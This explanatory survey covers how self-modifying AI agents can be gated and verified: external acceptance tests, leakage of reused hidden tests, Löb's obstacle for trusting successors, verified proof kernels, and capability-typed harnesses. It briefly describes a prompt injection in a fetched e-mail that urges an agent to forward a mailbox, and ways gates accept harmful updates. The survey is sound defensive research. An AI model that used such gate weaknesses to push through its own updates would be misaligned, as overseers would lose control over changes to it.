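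Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. Some models never found a good strategy, and their tests were too easy to reveal this. Others found one and later overwrote it. In one run on Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program scored 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100%. A program can pass its own tests and still perform badly without any deliberate cheating, because the tests and the program can rest on the same mistaken assumption.

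Stricter rules for self-written tests didn't solve the problem. One rule allowed only changes that strengthened the tests, and another required each new program to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of six models ended with a lower average score on Breakout than with no rule.

A general limit applies to any gate that relies only on what the agent can see. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the gate rejects an update that does no harm, and $\beta$ the probability that it accepts one that makes the agent worse. Let $d$ be the most that the probability of any observable result can differ between these two cases. Then

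$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - d.$$

For example, if $d$ is 0.1, at least one of the two error rates must be 45% or higher, whatever decision rule the gate uses. New evidence can lower this minimum only if it separates good updates from bad ones more clearly.

Guo and colleagues therefore added an external acceptance test. The surrounding software runs the old and new programs on game instances withheld from the model. If the new program does clearly worse, the software restores the old program and its tests. The model receives only the decision to accept or reject its update.

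On Breakout, this raised the average final score of all six models, in the best case from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini-3-Flash. Each average comes from three runs, and the runs varied a lot. In 12 comparisons on three other games, the external test gave a better result in nine, the same result in two and a worse result in one.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the test being external. In a smaller experiment on Breakout, four models made the same number of proposals under each condition. The average final score was 7.7 without a gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the model's own tests and kept the old version after a rejection, and 15.4 with the external test. Most of the gain came from being able to keep the old version. But in the main experiment, which didn't equalise the number of proposals, the gate based on the model's own tests scored lower than no gate for three of the five models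 that finished in time.

The external test also made mistakes. In one run, it accepted an update that raised the test score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the hidden evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8. This is another case of drift, this time from a small sample of games rather than a time limit. The test rejected 19 later proposals, so the hidden evaluation score stayed at 13.8.

When Guo and colleagues revealed the test's scores to the models after each rejection, five of the six did worse on Breakout than when the scores were secret, and none did better. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows that even a hidden test that returns only "accept" or "reject" loses its value with reuse. Suppose the test is one task, drawn once at random from twenty, and each proposal can do exactly one of the twenty, a different one each time. The first proposal passes with probability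 1/20. After ten rejections, the next passes with probability 1/10, and one of the twenty proposals is certain to pass, although none can do more than one task. A statistical gate has to allow for this, for example by using fresh tests.

An agent may also have good reasons to revise its evaluator, since the first set of tests is rarely the best. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes scoring a fixed set of candidate programs with the old evaluator, the new one and a reference that the agent can't change. The comparison shows which decisions the revision changes and whether the reference supports them.

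A harmful update can also produce the same evidence as a harmless one. For each proposed update, *DoppelVet* (2026) constructs an alternative that the agent's own verifier can't tell apart from it. Before the agent stores either one, *DoppelVet* runs both from the same starting state and compares what they do. Over ten rounds of self-modification, this reduced the share of runs with any deterioration in safety from 30.39% to 0.43%.

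### Does a verified property survive the next change?

A gate checks each update when it arrives, but the owner might prefer to know beforehand that a property she has verified will survive every future change. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this is impossible for an AI system with unrestricted abilities.

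He represents self-modification as a fixed procedure $\Phi$ that turns each version's code into the next version's code. $\Phi$ preserves a property $P$ for a program if the program and its successor either both have $P$ or both lack it. He proves that no procedure can decide this for every program when the successor's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour and $\Phi$ preserves $P$ for some programs but not others. Under these conditions, being a program for which $\Phi$ preserves $P$ is itself a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

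Knowing that the current version has $P$ can be enough to predict whether the next one will, even if the system is still changing what it does. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no procedure can make this prediction, but that doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In it, $P$ means answering every possible input, and $\Phi$ produces a successor that answers at most one. Every version with $P$ therefore loses it at the next step, so the correct prediction for a version known to have $P$ is always "no". The theorem's difficulty comes from programs that we don't already know to have or lack $P$.

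His conclusion is correct for some other update procedures. Suppose the property is that the agent eventually decides claim A, and each new version handles claim A the way its predecessor handled claim B. An agent that decides A at once, but must solve a puzzle before deciding B, has the property. Its successor must solve the puzzle before deciding A, so it has the property if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Whether we can predict that a property will persist therefore depends on what the updates are allowed to do.

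A second theorem concerns checks that test a system on finitely many inputs and approve it if every answer is right. For any series of such checks, there is a series of system versions that each answer correctly on the inputs being tested at the time and wrongly on all others. Every version passes, however fast the sets of tested inputs grow. Gumbau Mezquita extends this result to every verifier that finishes, but the proof covers only verifiers that judge by observed answers. Lamport's proof for the message buffer covers infinitely many runs because it is based on the program's instructions.

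He argues that adding more AI systems as supervisors doesn't help, because each supervisor's reliability is equally hard to predict. That theorem assumes that the supervisors rewrite themselves too, but the owner could keep the supervisors fixed. He also warns, more practically, that verification takes time, so an agent that switches to its new version immediately acts unverified until the check ends.

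Repeating the check is one way to avoid predicting the future. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports that a system's original safety invariants all held without modification when its developers rechecked them at six successive releases. One release added a capability without needing a new invariant. The developers are reporting on their own system, and each check covers only the release on which they ran it.

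Gumbau Mezquita grants that his theorem may not apply if $\Phi$ can make only a small, fixed set of changes. Lu's framework begins with restrictions of this kind, whereas Moser and colleagues let the agent propose any program, including one that runs the gate, and require a verdict on whether the proposed program is better. Lu limits the length of every candidate and the running time of every check, and uses one fixed procedure to decide which candidates to admit and another to check their outputs. He also assumes that for every admitted version, the checker accepts only correct outputs. This assumption has to be proved separately, because checking a candidate's syntax doesn't establish it.

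Given those assumptions, no sequence of admitted self-modifications can get an incorrect output accepted. The assumptions also limit what the agent can gain by rewriting itself. Lu compares the tasks on which the new version can get a solution accepted with those on which the old version could have, using any help its interface allowed. The new version can handle an additional task only if it has permissions the old one lacked, or if its checker accepts something the old checker would have rejected. An agent that only gets better at searching stays within the old limits, though it may find solutions much faster.

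Lu demonstrates the difference with a program that repairs small logical formulas. Each formula has eight inputs and seven operators, and each operator can be "and", "or" or "exclusive or". The program can produce $3^4 = 81$ different functions if it may change only the four lowest operators, and $3^7 = 2{,}187$ if it may change all seven. With all seven open to change, trying candidates blindly took an average of 1,094 calls to the checker. Using the checker's counterexamples to skip candidates that were bound to fail reduced the average to about 10. This made the search faster, but only the wider permissions increased the number of functions the program could reach.

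This suggests separating two kinds of update to the refund agent. The owner can let the agent rewrite how it searches for a reply without verifying the payment limit again, as long as a fixed checker enforces the limit and the agent can't change its own permissions. If an update changes the permissions or the checker, she needs a new proof that the limit holds. The proof about payments doesn't cover the quality of the replies, so the agent can stay within its limits and still get worse at deciding refunds.

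## Can a system prove that its own new rules are sound?

A new rule needs hardly any proof if it only shortens reasoning that the old rules already allow. Take the refund agent's original rules, R1 to R4, and the 620-dollar television. The shop's records show that the television is damaged, that the account holder made the claim and that an employee's approval is on file. R1 then derives that the claim counts as approved, R2 that it qualifies, and R4 that the agent should pay it. None of these steps depends on the amount, the customer's name or the kind of goods, so they work for any claim $c$ with the same three facts. The agent can store them as one rule:

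$$\mathrm{Damaged}(c) \wedge \mathrm{Holder}(c) \wedge \mathrm{Recorded}(c) \rightarrow \mathrm{Pay}(c).$$

The new rule is sound if R1, R2 and R4 are. It also can't break the owner's invariant, because the agent could already derive every payment the new rule derives.

### Shortcuts from a single example

Tom Mitchell and colleagues gave this method, explanation-based learning, a general form in 1986. The learner starts with a set of rules (its domain theory), a concept such as "claims to pay", and one example. It proves from the rules that the example fits the concept, discards every fact that the proof didn't use, and replaces particular names with variables. The remaining conditions must also be easy to check, so the new rule uses the database record instead of the derived status "approved". One example is enough because the proof justifies the rule, and more examples would not strengthen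 it.

A proven shortcut can still be wrong if the rules it came from are wrong. Suppose R2 wrongly covers damage that the customer caused. An agent using the shortcut will then pay for that damage too, even after the owner corrects R2, because the shortcut still contains the old condition. To prevent this, the agent can record which rules each shortcut came from and delete the shortcut when any of those rules changes. Shortcuts also take time to use, because the agent has to compare each of them with every new claim. Steven Minton showed in 1988 that a system can learn so many shortcuts that it becomes slower than before.

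Soar, a problem-solving architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, learns in a similar way, called chunking. When Soar's rules don't determine what to do next, it creates a subgoal to work that out. Once it has a result, it traces which facts from before the subgoal led to it. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, called a chunk, and the result becomes the rule's conclusion.

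A chunk can be too general even if every original rule is right, because the trace may omit something that the result depended on. Suppose a member returns a lamp without a receipt, and the refund agent has no rule for this. In a subgoal, it copies any fraud warnings from the customer's file into its working notes, finds none there, and accepts the return. The trace includes the facts "member" and "lamp", but not the absence of a warning, because that left no entry in the notes. The resulting chunk accepts lamps from all members, including those with fraud warnings. Soar's developers described this kind of overgeneralisation in 1986, and later versions have a setting that blocks learning when a result depends on something being absent from the subgoal's notes.

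A system has no proof of the rules it induces from examples. The rule "A customer whose last three claims succeeded counts as approved" came from a pattern in employees' decisions. It doesn't follow from R1 to R4, and 200 cases that fit the pattern don't rule out an exception. An induced rule can lead the agent to conclusions it could never have reached before, which makes it potentially more useful than a shortcut but also more dangerous. To prove the rule sound, the agent would need a further premise, such as "employees approve every customer of this kind", which is also unproven.

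### A small kernel

Chunking can go wrong because the same mechanism both creates a rule and certifies it. LCF, a theorem prover that Robin Milner's group developed in the 1970s, separates these two jobs. As Davis and Myreen (2015) explain in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, an LCF-style prover has a special data type for theorems, and only a few functions, called the kernel, can create values of that type. Each kernel function carries out one basic inference rule of the logic. The programming language's type system stops all other code from creating theorems, so every theorem comes from the basic rules.

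Anyone can now add a new proof procedure, however complicated or unreliable, as long as it gets its theorems from the kernel. The refund agent's kernel could have one function for each of R1 to R4, and the payment system could require a theorem of the form $\mathrm{Pay}(c)$ before releasing any money. The agent would write its shortcut as a procedure that takes the three facts and calls R1, R2 and R4 in turn. If the procedure left out the call to R1, the call to R4 would fail for lack of an approval. A customer might miss a refund, but the mistake couldn't cause an unjustified payment.

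The kernel can be as small as about 400 lines, as in HOL Light, a prover of this type. The trusted base is much larger because it includes the software that runs the kernel. Davis and Myreen put the source code of the usual language systems at roughly 15 to 50 megabytes, and the kernels at a few thousand lines at most.

The disadvantage is speed, because a procedure has to go through the basic steps every time it runs, no matter how often it has run before. The shortcut saves the agent from searching for a derivation, but the agent still has to carry out every step of it.

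### Proving a procedure once

Reflection gets rid of the repetition. The user proves once that a procedure always gives correct results, and from then on the prover runs it without the basic steps. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore introduced a method of this kind in 1981. A user of their prover could write a function that rewrites formulas, for example by cancelling terms that occur on both sides of an equation. They called it a metafunction, because it treats formulas as data. Before the prover would use a metafunction $f$, the user had to prove, in the prover's own logic, that $f$ never changes a formula's value:

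$$\forall e\;\forall a\quad \mathrm{Value}(f(e),a) = \mathrm{Value}(e,a).$$

Here $e$ is any well-formed formula and $a$ assigns values to its variables. For example, if $f$ turns $x + y = x + z$ into $y = z$, the two equations are true for exactly the same numbers. Once the proof is complete, the prover can run $f$ as ordinary compiled code and accept its output.

The guarantee for a metafunction depends on the prover that checked its proof. Boyer and Moore's prover was a large program without a small kernel. Jared Davis built a similar prover, Milawa, that starts from a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp code.

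### The Milawa chain

The kernel first uses a simple proof checker. A proof is a tree of steps, each of which names a basic rule, a conclusion and the earlier results it uses, and the checker examines every step. Proofs in this form are extremely long, so the kernel has a command called "switch" that replaces the checker with one that a user has written. The kernel obeys the command only if the user has already proved a formula called the fidelity claim. Leaving out the lists of axioms and earlier theorems, it is roughly

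$$\forall x\;\bigl(\mathrm{New}(x) \rightarrow \exists p\;(\mathrm{Old}(p) \wedge \mathrm{concl}(p) = \mathrm{concl}(x))\bigr).$$

$\mathrm{New}(x)$ means that the new checker accepts $x$ as a proof, and $\mathrm{concl}(x)$ is the formula that $x$ claims to prove. $\mathrm{Old}$ stands for the original checker, however many times it has been replaced. In words, if the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, that formula also has a complete proof in basic steps.

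The chain has eleven levels, which work as follows:

1. The Level 1 checker accepts only basic steps. To get from "$A$ or $B$" to "$B$ or $A$", a proof first states "not $A$, or $A$" and then combines the two statements by a rule called cut.
2. The Level 2 checker accepts this swap as a single step, along with 25 other simple logical manipulations. Each of the 26 has a builder, a function that writes out the full Level 1 proof. Davis proved that each builder's output is well formed, has the right conclusion and passes the original checker. Level 2's fidelity claim follows from these theorems.
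3. The Level 1 checker verifies the proof of that claim, which takes up 1.7 gigabytes and includes 4,188 theorems. The kernel then switches to Level 2.
4. Level 2 checks the fidelity claim for Level 3, which adds rules about equality and basic functions. Level 3 does the same for Level 4, and so on.

After a switch, the new checker doesn't call the builders, because the theorem already shows that they could produce the missing steps. The chain needs its intermediate levels because a proof of the final checker's fidelity written only in basic steps would be too big to construct.

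To show what each level gains, Davis and Myreen took one moderately difficult proof, about Milawa's procedure for evaluating expressions, and tried to build it at every level:

| Level | What it adds | Size (million memory cells) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules only | Too large to build | – |
| 2 | Simple logical manipulations | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
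| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional rules | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | All remaining proof procedures | 27 | 163 |

The Level 1 attempt failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Level 11 accepts whole sequences of proof procedures as a single step, which makes this proof about 300 times smaller than at Level 2.

An induction shows why the last checker is as reliable as the first. Suppose Level 5 accepts only formulas that have Level 1 proofs, and it has accepted Level 6's fidelity claim, which states that Level 6 also accepts only formulas with Level 1 proofs. That claim then has a Level 1 proof, so it is true if Level 1 proves only true statements. The argument needs Level 1 to be sound, not just consistent, because a logic free of contradictions can still prove that a proof exists when there isn't one.

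The program that the kernel runs could also differ from the mathematical function that the fidelity claim describes. Milawa prevents this by creating the program and the logical definition from the same text, and by not letting users redefine the kernel's own functions.

### What the final theorem covers

Everything above depends on the original checker, the rest of the kernel and the software that runs them. Davis and Myreen verified these in HOL4, a separate LCF-style prover. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's code implements this logic faithfully, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system they wrote for the purpose, runs the code correctly on a model of an x86 processor.

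Together these results prove that, whatever input it receives, the kernel running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or reports only formulas that are true in Milawa's logic. The theorem covers every use of the switch command, including a switch to a checker that nobody has written yet. It holds before the system has adopted any new procedures, which is the kind of guarantee the shop's owner was looking for.

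The theorem would also be true of a system that always stopped with an error. Davis and Myreen ruled that out by running the whole chain on Jitawa, which took five days and ended without an error. The verification also revealed two minor bugs in a kernel that several careful people had already reviewed, though neither seemed to let anyone prove a false statement.

The trusted base still includes HOL4 and the computer it ran on, the processor model, the operating system, a small unverified program that handles memory, input and output, and the definition of "true in Milawa's logic". Davis and Myreen estimate that developing and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. They kept the logic and programming language simple, and expect a mainstream prover to be considerably harder to verify.

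In this way, the refund agent could adopt any procedure that reaches the old conclusions faster, but it couldn't adopt telephone approvals, because no derivation from R1 through R4 supports them.

### The Gödel machine

Many useful updates change what a system concludes or does, so the old rules can't serve as the standard for judging them. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that uses expected utility instead. The machine has a utility function that scores how well things turn out over the rest of its life. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own program and its environment. While it does its normal work, a part of the program searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, once it has found a proof that

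$$\mathbb{E}[\text{utility} \mid \text{rewrite now}] > \mathbb{E}[\text{utility} \mid \text{keep searching}].$$

The right-hand side makes this condition demanding, because the proof must account for the possibility that the machine would find an even better rewrite if it kept searching. Showing that the new program is better than the current one isn't enough. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available, judged by the axioms and the utility function.

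The proof therefore depends on the accuracy of the axioms, much as explanation-based learning depends on the accuracy of its domain theory. Before the refund agent can replace its lookup of old orders with a quick guess, it has to prove a claim about future profits, so its axioms must include probabilities for what customers will claim. If the axioms underestimate fraud, the agent may correctly prove that a harmful rewrite has the higher expected utility. Some later designs keep the machine's name but accept statistical evidence instead of a proof.

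Moser and colleagues describe the Gödel machine as the standard example of a gate that accepts an update only with a proof that the update is an improvement. If its proof system is sound, such a gate never accepts a bad update, but they argue that it fails to accept infinitely many good ones. Their argument again scores an agent 1 if it eventually pays a certain claim and 0 otherwise, so an update from $p$ to $q$ is an improvement if $q$ eventually pays the claim and $p$ never does.

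Running $q$ is enough to confirm that it pays. But if $p$ has to solve a puzzle before paying, confirming that it never pays means confirming that the puzzle has no solution, so the set of real improvements isn't confirmable. The set of updates the gate can accept is confirmable, because each has a proof, so the two sets must differ. Since a sound gate accepts only real improvements, it must miss some of them. In fact, it must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only a finite number, someone could add them to its list by hand and get a procedure that confirms every improvement, which is impossible.

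With this score, the gate misses an improvement only when nobody can prove that the current agent fails. If the current agent refuses the claim, every real improvement can be certified by the number of steps the new version takes to succeed. The owner would probably care about a more ambitious score, such as 1 if the agent eventually decides every claim and 0 otherwise. A proof gate then misses infinitely many improvements even if the current agent plainly fails, because no procedure can confirm every program that always answers. Adding true axioms lets the gate accept more updates, but the same argument applies to the larger system.

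For a real shop, a lack of suitable axioms is likely to be a problem long before these limits matter, because it is hard to see what premises anyone could use to prove a theorem about next year's customers.

### Trusting a successor

A machine that rewrites its own proof searcher also needs some reason to trust the proofs its new version will act on, which don't exist yet. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, model this problem with agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They call such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

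Suppose the old and new versions of the refund agent both use a theory $T$, a consistent set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. Each version performs an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement "$T$ proves $\varphi$", which we can express in $T$ itself by treating proofs as data. By studying the new version's code, the old version can prove for every action $b$ that

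$$\text{the new version does } b \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b).$$

It would like to conclude that everything the new version does is safe. For that it needs one more link:

$$\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(b).$$

The old version already relies on $T$ for its own actions, but $T$ proves the link only for actions that it already proves safe. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955: if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$. If $T$ proved the link for every action, it would prove every action safe, including an unapproved payment of 800 dollars.

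Löb's proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself. Just as a program can obtain its own code, a theory with enough arithmetic has a sentence $\psi$ for which it proves

$$\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi).$$

Now suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. The proof continues in four steps:

1. If $T$ proves $\psi$, then it proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$. It also proves $\Box\psi$, because it can check its own proof of $\psi$. It therefore proves $\varphi$. All of this reasoning can take place inside $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
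2. Combining this with the supposition, $T$ proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
3. That statement is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$.
4. Since $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi$. By step 2, it proves $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the supposition amounts to $T$ proving its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, $T$ then proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. No consistent theory of this kind can therefore prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

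The old version can still approve the new one if it proves for itself that each of the new version's actions is safe. But then it has to do the new version's work in advance, and the usual reason for building a new version is that it will find good actions the old one couldn't.

### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give the old version a stronger theory. Let $T'$ be $T$ plus the axiom $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ for every $\varphi$, where $\Box$ still refers to proofs in $T$. An agent that uses $T'$ can approve a successor that uses $T$. John Harrison's work on HOL Light has this structure. According to Davis and Myreen, he used higher-order logic with an extra axiom to prove the ordinary version consistent, and used the ordinary version to prove that a version with one axiom removed is consistent. Each generation of a self-modifying agent therefore has a weaker theory than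 the last. If the owner starts with ten such theories, the agent can rewrite itself nine times, and the final version can't approve any successor by this method.

Benja Fallenstein proposed a way for every generation of agents to use the same theory. The theory contains a whole number $\kappa$ whose value is left unspecified, and an agent proves only that nothing unsafe will happen for the next $\kappa$ steps. An extra axiom lets the agent trust whatever its successor proves about $\kappa$, but only after replacing $\kappa$ with $\kappa - 1$. If the agent's own next step is safe and its successor keeps things safe for $\kappa - 1$ steps, then all $\kappa$ steps are safe. Self-reference no longer causes a contradiction because $\kappa$ is reduced by one each time an agent trusts its successor. The tradeoff is that the agent no longer claims that its line of successors will be safe forever.

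A system can also trust its successors too much, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose each version of the refund agent may postpone a claim if it can prove that a later version will decide it. The next version follows the same rule, so it will either decide the claim or postpone it with a proof that a later version will decide it. If the current version could fully trust that proof, it could conclude that the claim will be decided and postpone it too. Every version could then do the same, and the customer would never get a decision.

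The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* list two further proposals: limiting the length of proofs and using probabilistic logic. For the first, $T$ can prove "if there is a proof of $\varphi$ with at most $k$ symbols, then $\varphi$" for any fixed $k$, by checking every text of up to $k$ symbols. If one of them is a proof of $\varphi$, $T$ has proved $\varphi$, and otherwise the condition is false. An old version could therefore trust a successor that acts only on proofs within this limit. But the successor has to ignore longer proofs, and the number of texts to check grows exponentially with $k$, so this direct method is useless for proofs of any realistic length.

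An agent could also reason probabilistically, acting on a high probability that its successor's conclusions are right instead of needing $\Box\,\mathrm{Safe}(b) \rightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(b)$ as a theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to such agents, but adds that he didn't show that they preserve their properties from one generation to the next. The paper sketches results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Small risks still add up over many rewrites. If each of 100 rewrites has a 99% chance of preserving a safety property, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that the property survives them all is about 37%.

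Weakening the theory enough can even make the self-referential argument fail. The logician Dan Willard constructed systems of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. These systems can't prove that every two numbers have a product, which prevents the construction of sentences like $\psi$. An agent that relied on one would have to do without much of ordinary mathematics. The old version also needs more than consistency, because a consistent theory can still prove that an unsafe action is safe.

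Milawa uses ordinary arithmetic and rewrites its checker ten times without meeting the obstacle. Its fidelity claim is that the original checker could have accepted anything the new one accepts, given a longer proof. This claim is only about what each checker can prove, so Milawa never has to prove that its theorems are true. Davis and Myreen prove that from outside, in HOL4, whose logic is stronger than Milawa's. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only what a theory can prove about itself.

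A refund agent could copy this arrangement by proving that its successor acts only when $T$ proves the action safe, rather than proving that all the successor's actions will be safe. It can do this by examining the successor's code, without the link that Löb's theorem rules out. The owner then has to decide for herself whether $T$ is sound, but only once, because $T$ stays the same through every rewrite. Keeping $T$ fixed also means that no successor can act on a safety argument that goes beyond $T$, even a correct one.

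## What can types and permissions guarantee about code an agent writes for itself?

Proving that the agent's new code decides refunds well would require premises about future customers that nobody has. The owner can much more easily prove that the code can't exceed fixed permissions, for instance that it can pay only through a function that enforces the 500-dollar limit. A checker can often determine from the code's text what the code can reach, but this doesn't show whether the code does its job.

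### Code that arrives with a proof

In 1997 George Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described how a computer could safely run a program supplied by a stranger. Whoever runs the program, the consumer, publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and a condition that must hold before each one. Whoever supplies it, the producer, has to prove that the program keeps to the policy. This takes three stages:

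1. Certification. The producer computes a formula from the program and the policy, called the verification condition, proves it, and attaches the proof to the program.
2. Validation. The consumer computes the formula again from the code it received and checks the attached proof against it.
3. Execution. The consumer runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

Suppose the shop's policy is that paying $a$ dollars on claim $c$ requires $a \le 500$ or a recorded approval. The agent submits the script "if the amount is at most 500, pay it, otherwise wait for an employee". The verification condition has one part for each branch:

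$$\bigl(a \le 500 \rightarrow (a \le 500 \vee \mathrm{Recorded}(c))\bigr) \wedge \bigl(a > 500 \rightarrow \mathrm{true}\bigr).$$

Both parts are true, and the proof takes a few lines. If someone changes the script's 500 to 5,000 in transit, the consumer computes a different formula, which is false for an unrecorded claim of 800 dollars, so it has no valid proof. If someone changes the 500 to 400, the new formula is true, and the script is still safe if it passes the proof check. Necula concludes that the consumer doesn't need to know who wrote the code or whether anyone altered it. The consumer has to trust only the policy and the short program that checks proofs.

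A program with loops also needs an invariant for each loop, like Lamport's assertions for the message buffer. Necula's main example is a hand-optimised machine-code routine that adds up a list of numbers, with a proof that it reads only memory it is allowed to read. In earlier work on filters for network traffic, loading a filter and checking its proof took one to three milliseconds and had to be done only once.

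Rice's theorem doesn't stand in the way, because the consumer may turn away a safe program that comes without a proof.

Necula compares safety proofs to types. A type describes what kind of value an expression has and what code may do with it. For many policies, the checker can tell from the types alone that a program complies, so no proof has to be attached. The Java and .NET platforms do this with bytecode, the compact instructions in which their programs are distributed. Before running it, they verify that it uses memory safely, respects types and follows the rules about which code may access what. They leave list lengths to run time, when each lookup of a list's tenth item, for example, includes a check that the list has at least ten. The systems below similarly check some properties before execution and others during it.

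### A plan checked before its first step

In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Erik Meijer proposed extending bytecode verification to AI agents. The agent writes a whole plan in a restricted format instead of calling tools one at a time. The surrounding software runs the plan only after a verifier has checked it against a policy.

Suppose a user asks her agent to fetch and summarise her e-mails. The policy forbids any data from fetched e-mails to end up in a message addressed outside her company. The request goes through the scheme as follows:

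1. The model writes a plan with three steps: fetch the e-mails and store them as `emails_fetched`, summarise these and store the result as `email_summary`, and return the summary to the user. It hasn't seen any of the e-mails yet.
2. The verifier traces where the fetched data goes. It flows into the summary and from there to the user. No step sends a message, so the plan complies.
3. The software runs the plan. One of the e-mails may contain text that reads like an instruction to forward the mailbox, but the steps are already fixed, so the text can't add one.

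Suppose a misleading description of the fetching tool led the model to add a step that sends the summary to an address outside the company. The verifier traces the data from `emails_fetched` through `email_summary` to the message body, detects that the address is external, and rejects the plan before the agent has fetched anything.

Meijer's second example shows how much depends on the specification. A user wants to delete two files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the plan deletes every file whose name ends in `.txt`. If the specification requires only that the two files be gone afterwards, this plan is correct. Meijer therefore adds a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same, to the deletion tool's specification. It requires that files not matching the given pattern remain untouched. This doesn't rule out the plan, because the plan passes `*.txt` to the tool and every file it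 deletes matches that pattern. The plan's own specification also needs a frame condition, that all files except `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` remain. With both conditions, the verifier rejects the `*.txt` plan and accepts one that deletes the two files by name.

The article is a proposal with worked examples and no measurements. Meijer says nobody has formally measured how planning everything in advance affects the quality of an agent's answers, though he expects it to help.

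### Permissions as values in a program

We can trace the data through a three-step plan by hand. For an ordinary program with loops and functions, the compiler can trace the data if the program represents permissions as values, called capabilities. Code can't forge a capability, and it needs the matching one to perform an effect such as writing to a file or sending a payment.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) defines a capability as a pair $\mathrm{Cap}[e, \varphi]$, where $e$ is a type of effect and $\varphi$ is a condition on its arguments. The refund agent could hold $\mathrm{Cap}[\mathrm{Pay}, \varphi]$ with

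$$\varphi(c, a) \;=\; a \le 500 \,\vee\, \mathrm{Recorded}(c).$$

A compiler can verify before a script runs that the script pays only through this capability. The amount is usually unknown until a customer makes a claim, so the payment function has to check $\varphi$ at run time, much as Java checks list lookups.

In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes Scala code while the agent is running. The compiler checks each piece of code against the program around it and accepts or rejects it as a whole. In one example, the code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. A system that discovers the error only while running the code has already changed the balance. LACUNA rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again with the compiler's error messages.

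An ordinary type check covers only the form of the code, such as whether it returns a number. Capture checking, an optional extension of Scala, also tracks which capabilities each piece of code can use. On a set of research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code the model wrote. On 392 customer-service tasks, the agent solved 76.0%, about as many as an ordinary agent.

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, use capture checking to protect secrets. They put secret data in a sealed container, and an agent's code can compute with it only through functions that hold no capabilities and therefore can't write, send or store anything. The result stays in a sealed container too. The refund agent could use the hidden fraud flag to rank accounts for a later investigation, but the compiler would reject any script in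 which the flag could affect a customer's letter. The compiler doesn't have to compare two executions to guarantee this, but it also rejects some harmless scripts, such as one that reads the flag and then writes the same letter either way. Odersky and colleagues report that agents could write code under these restrictions with no significant loss in performance.

### L3M: tools whose types list their permissions

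*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that add to their own tools. L3M, developed at Amazon, is a harness, the software that turns a model's requests into actions. It is written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, so its developers can prove theorems about the code that actually runs.

A person gives the agent a list of permissions, called a grant. When the agent starts, the harness creates a token for each permission. Effects are divided into classes, such as reading files, writing files and using the network, and each operation requires the token for its class. If the agent keeps repeating a procedure, it can write it as a Lean program, which becomes a new tool the next time the agent starts.

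Suppose the refund agent writes a program that reads the claims folder and lists every claim more than two days old. The harness makes three checks when it loads the program:

1. The seal. The program has to be a single expression made from permitted parts. It can't create tokens, use code that Lean marks as unsafe, or add axioms to Lean's standard three. The rule about axioms also excludes `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts instead of a missing proof. The harness checks the program's form before Lean processes the source, because processing it can already run code, and a rejection afterwards would come too late.
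2. The type. The program has to list the effect classes it uses, which Eisenach and colleagues call its footprint. It is written for an unknown host, so it can act only through the operations that the host hands to it, and the host hands over only those in the listed classes. The claims program lists "read files" and "read the clock", which it needs to work out how old each claim is. If it also fetched a web page, it would fail the type check.
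3. The surface. The harness compares the footprint with the classes open to programs, of which there are eleven, and with the agent's tokens. If the agent has no network token, the harness won't offer it a program that uses the network, even one that lists the network correctly.

The owner can tell from a program's type which kinds of effect it can have, without reading the program. The details are checked at run time. For example, a file token lists the folders the agent may use, and the harness checks every file request against that list.

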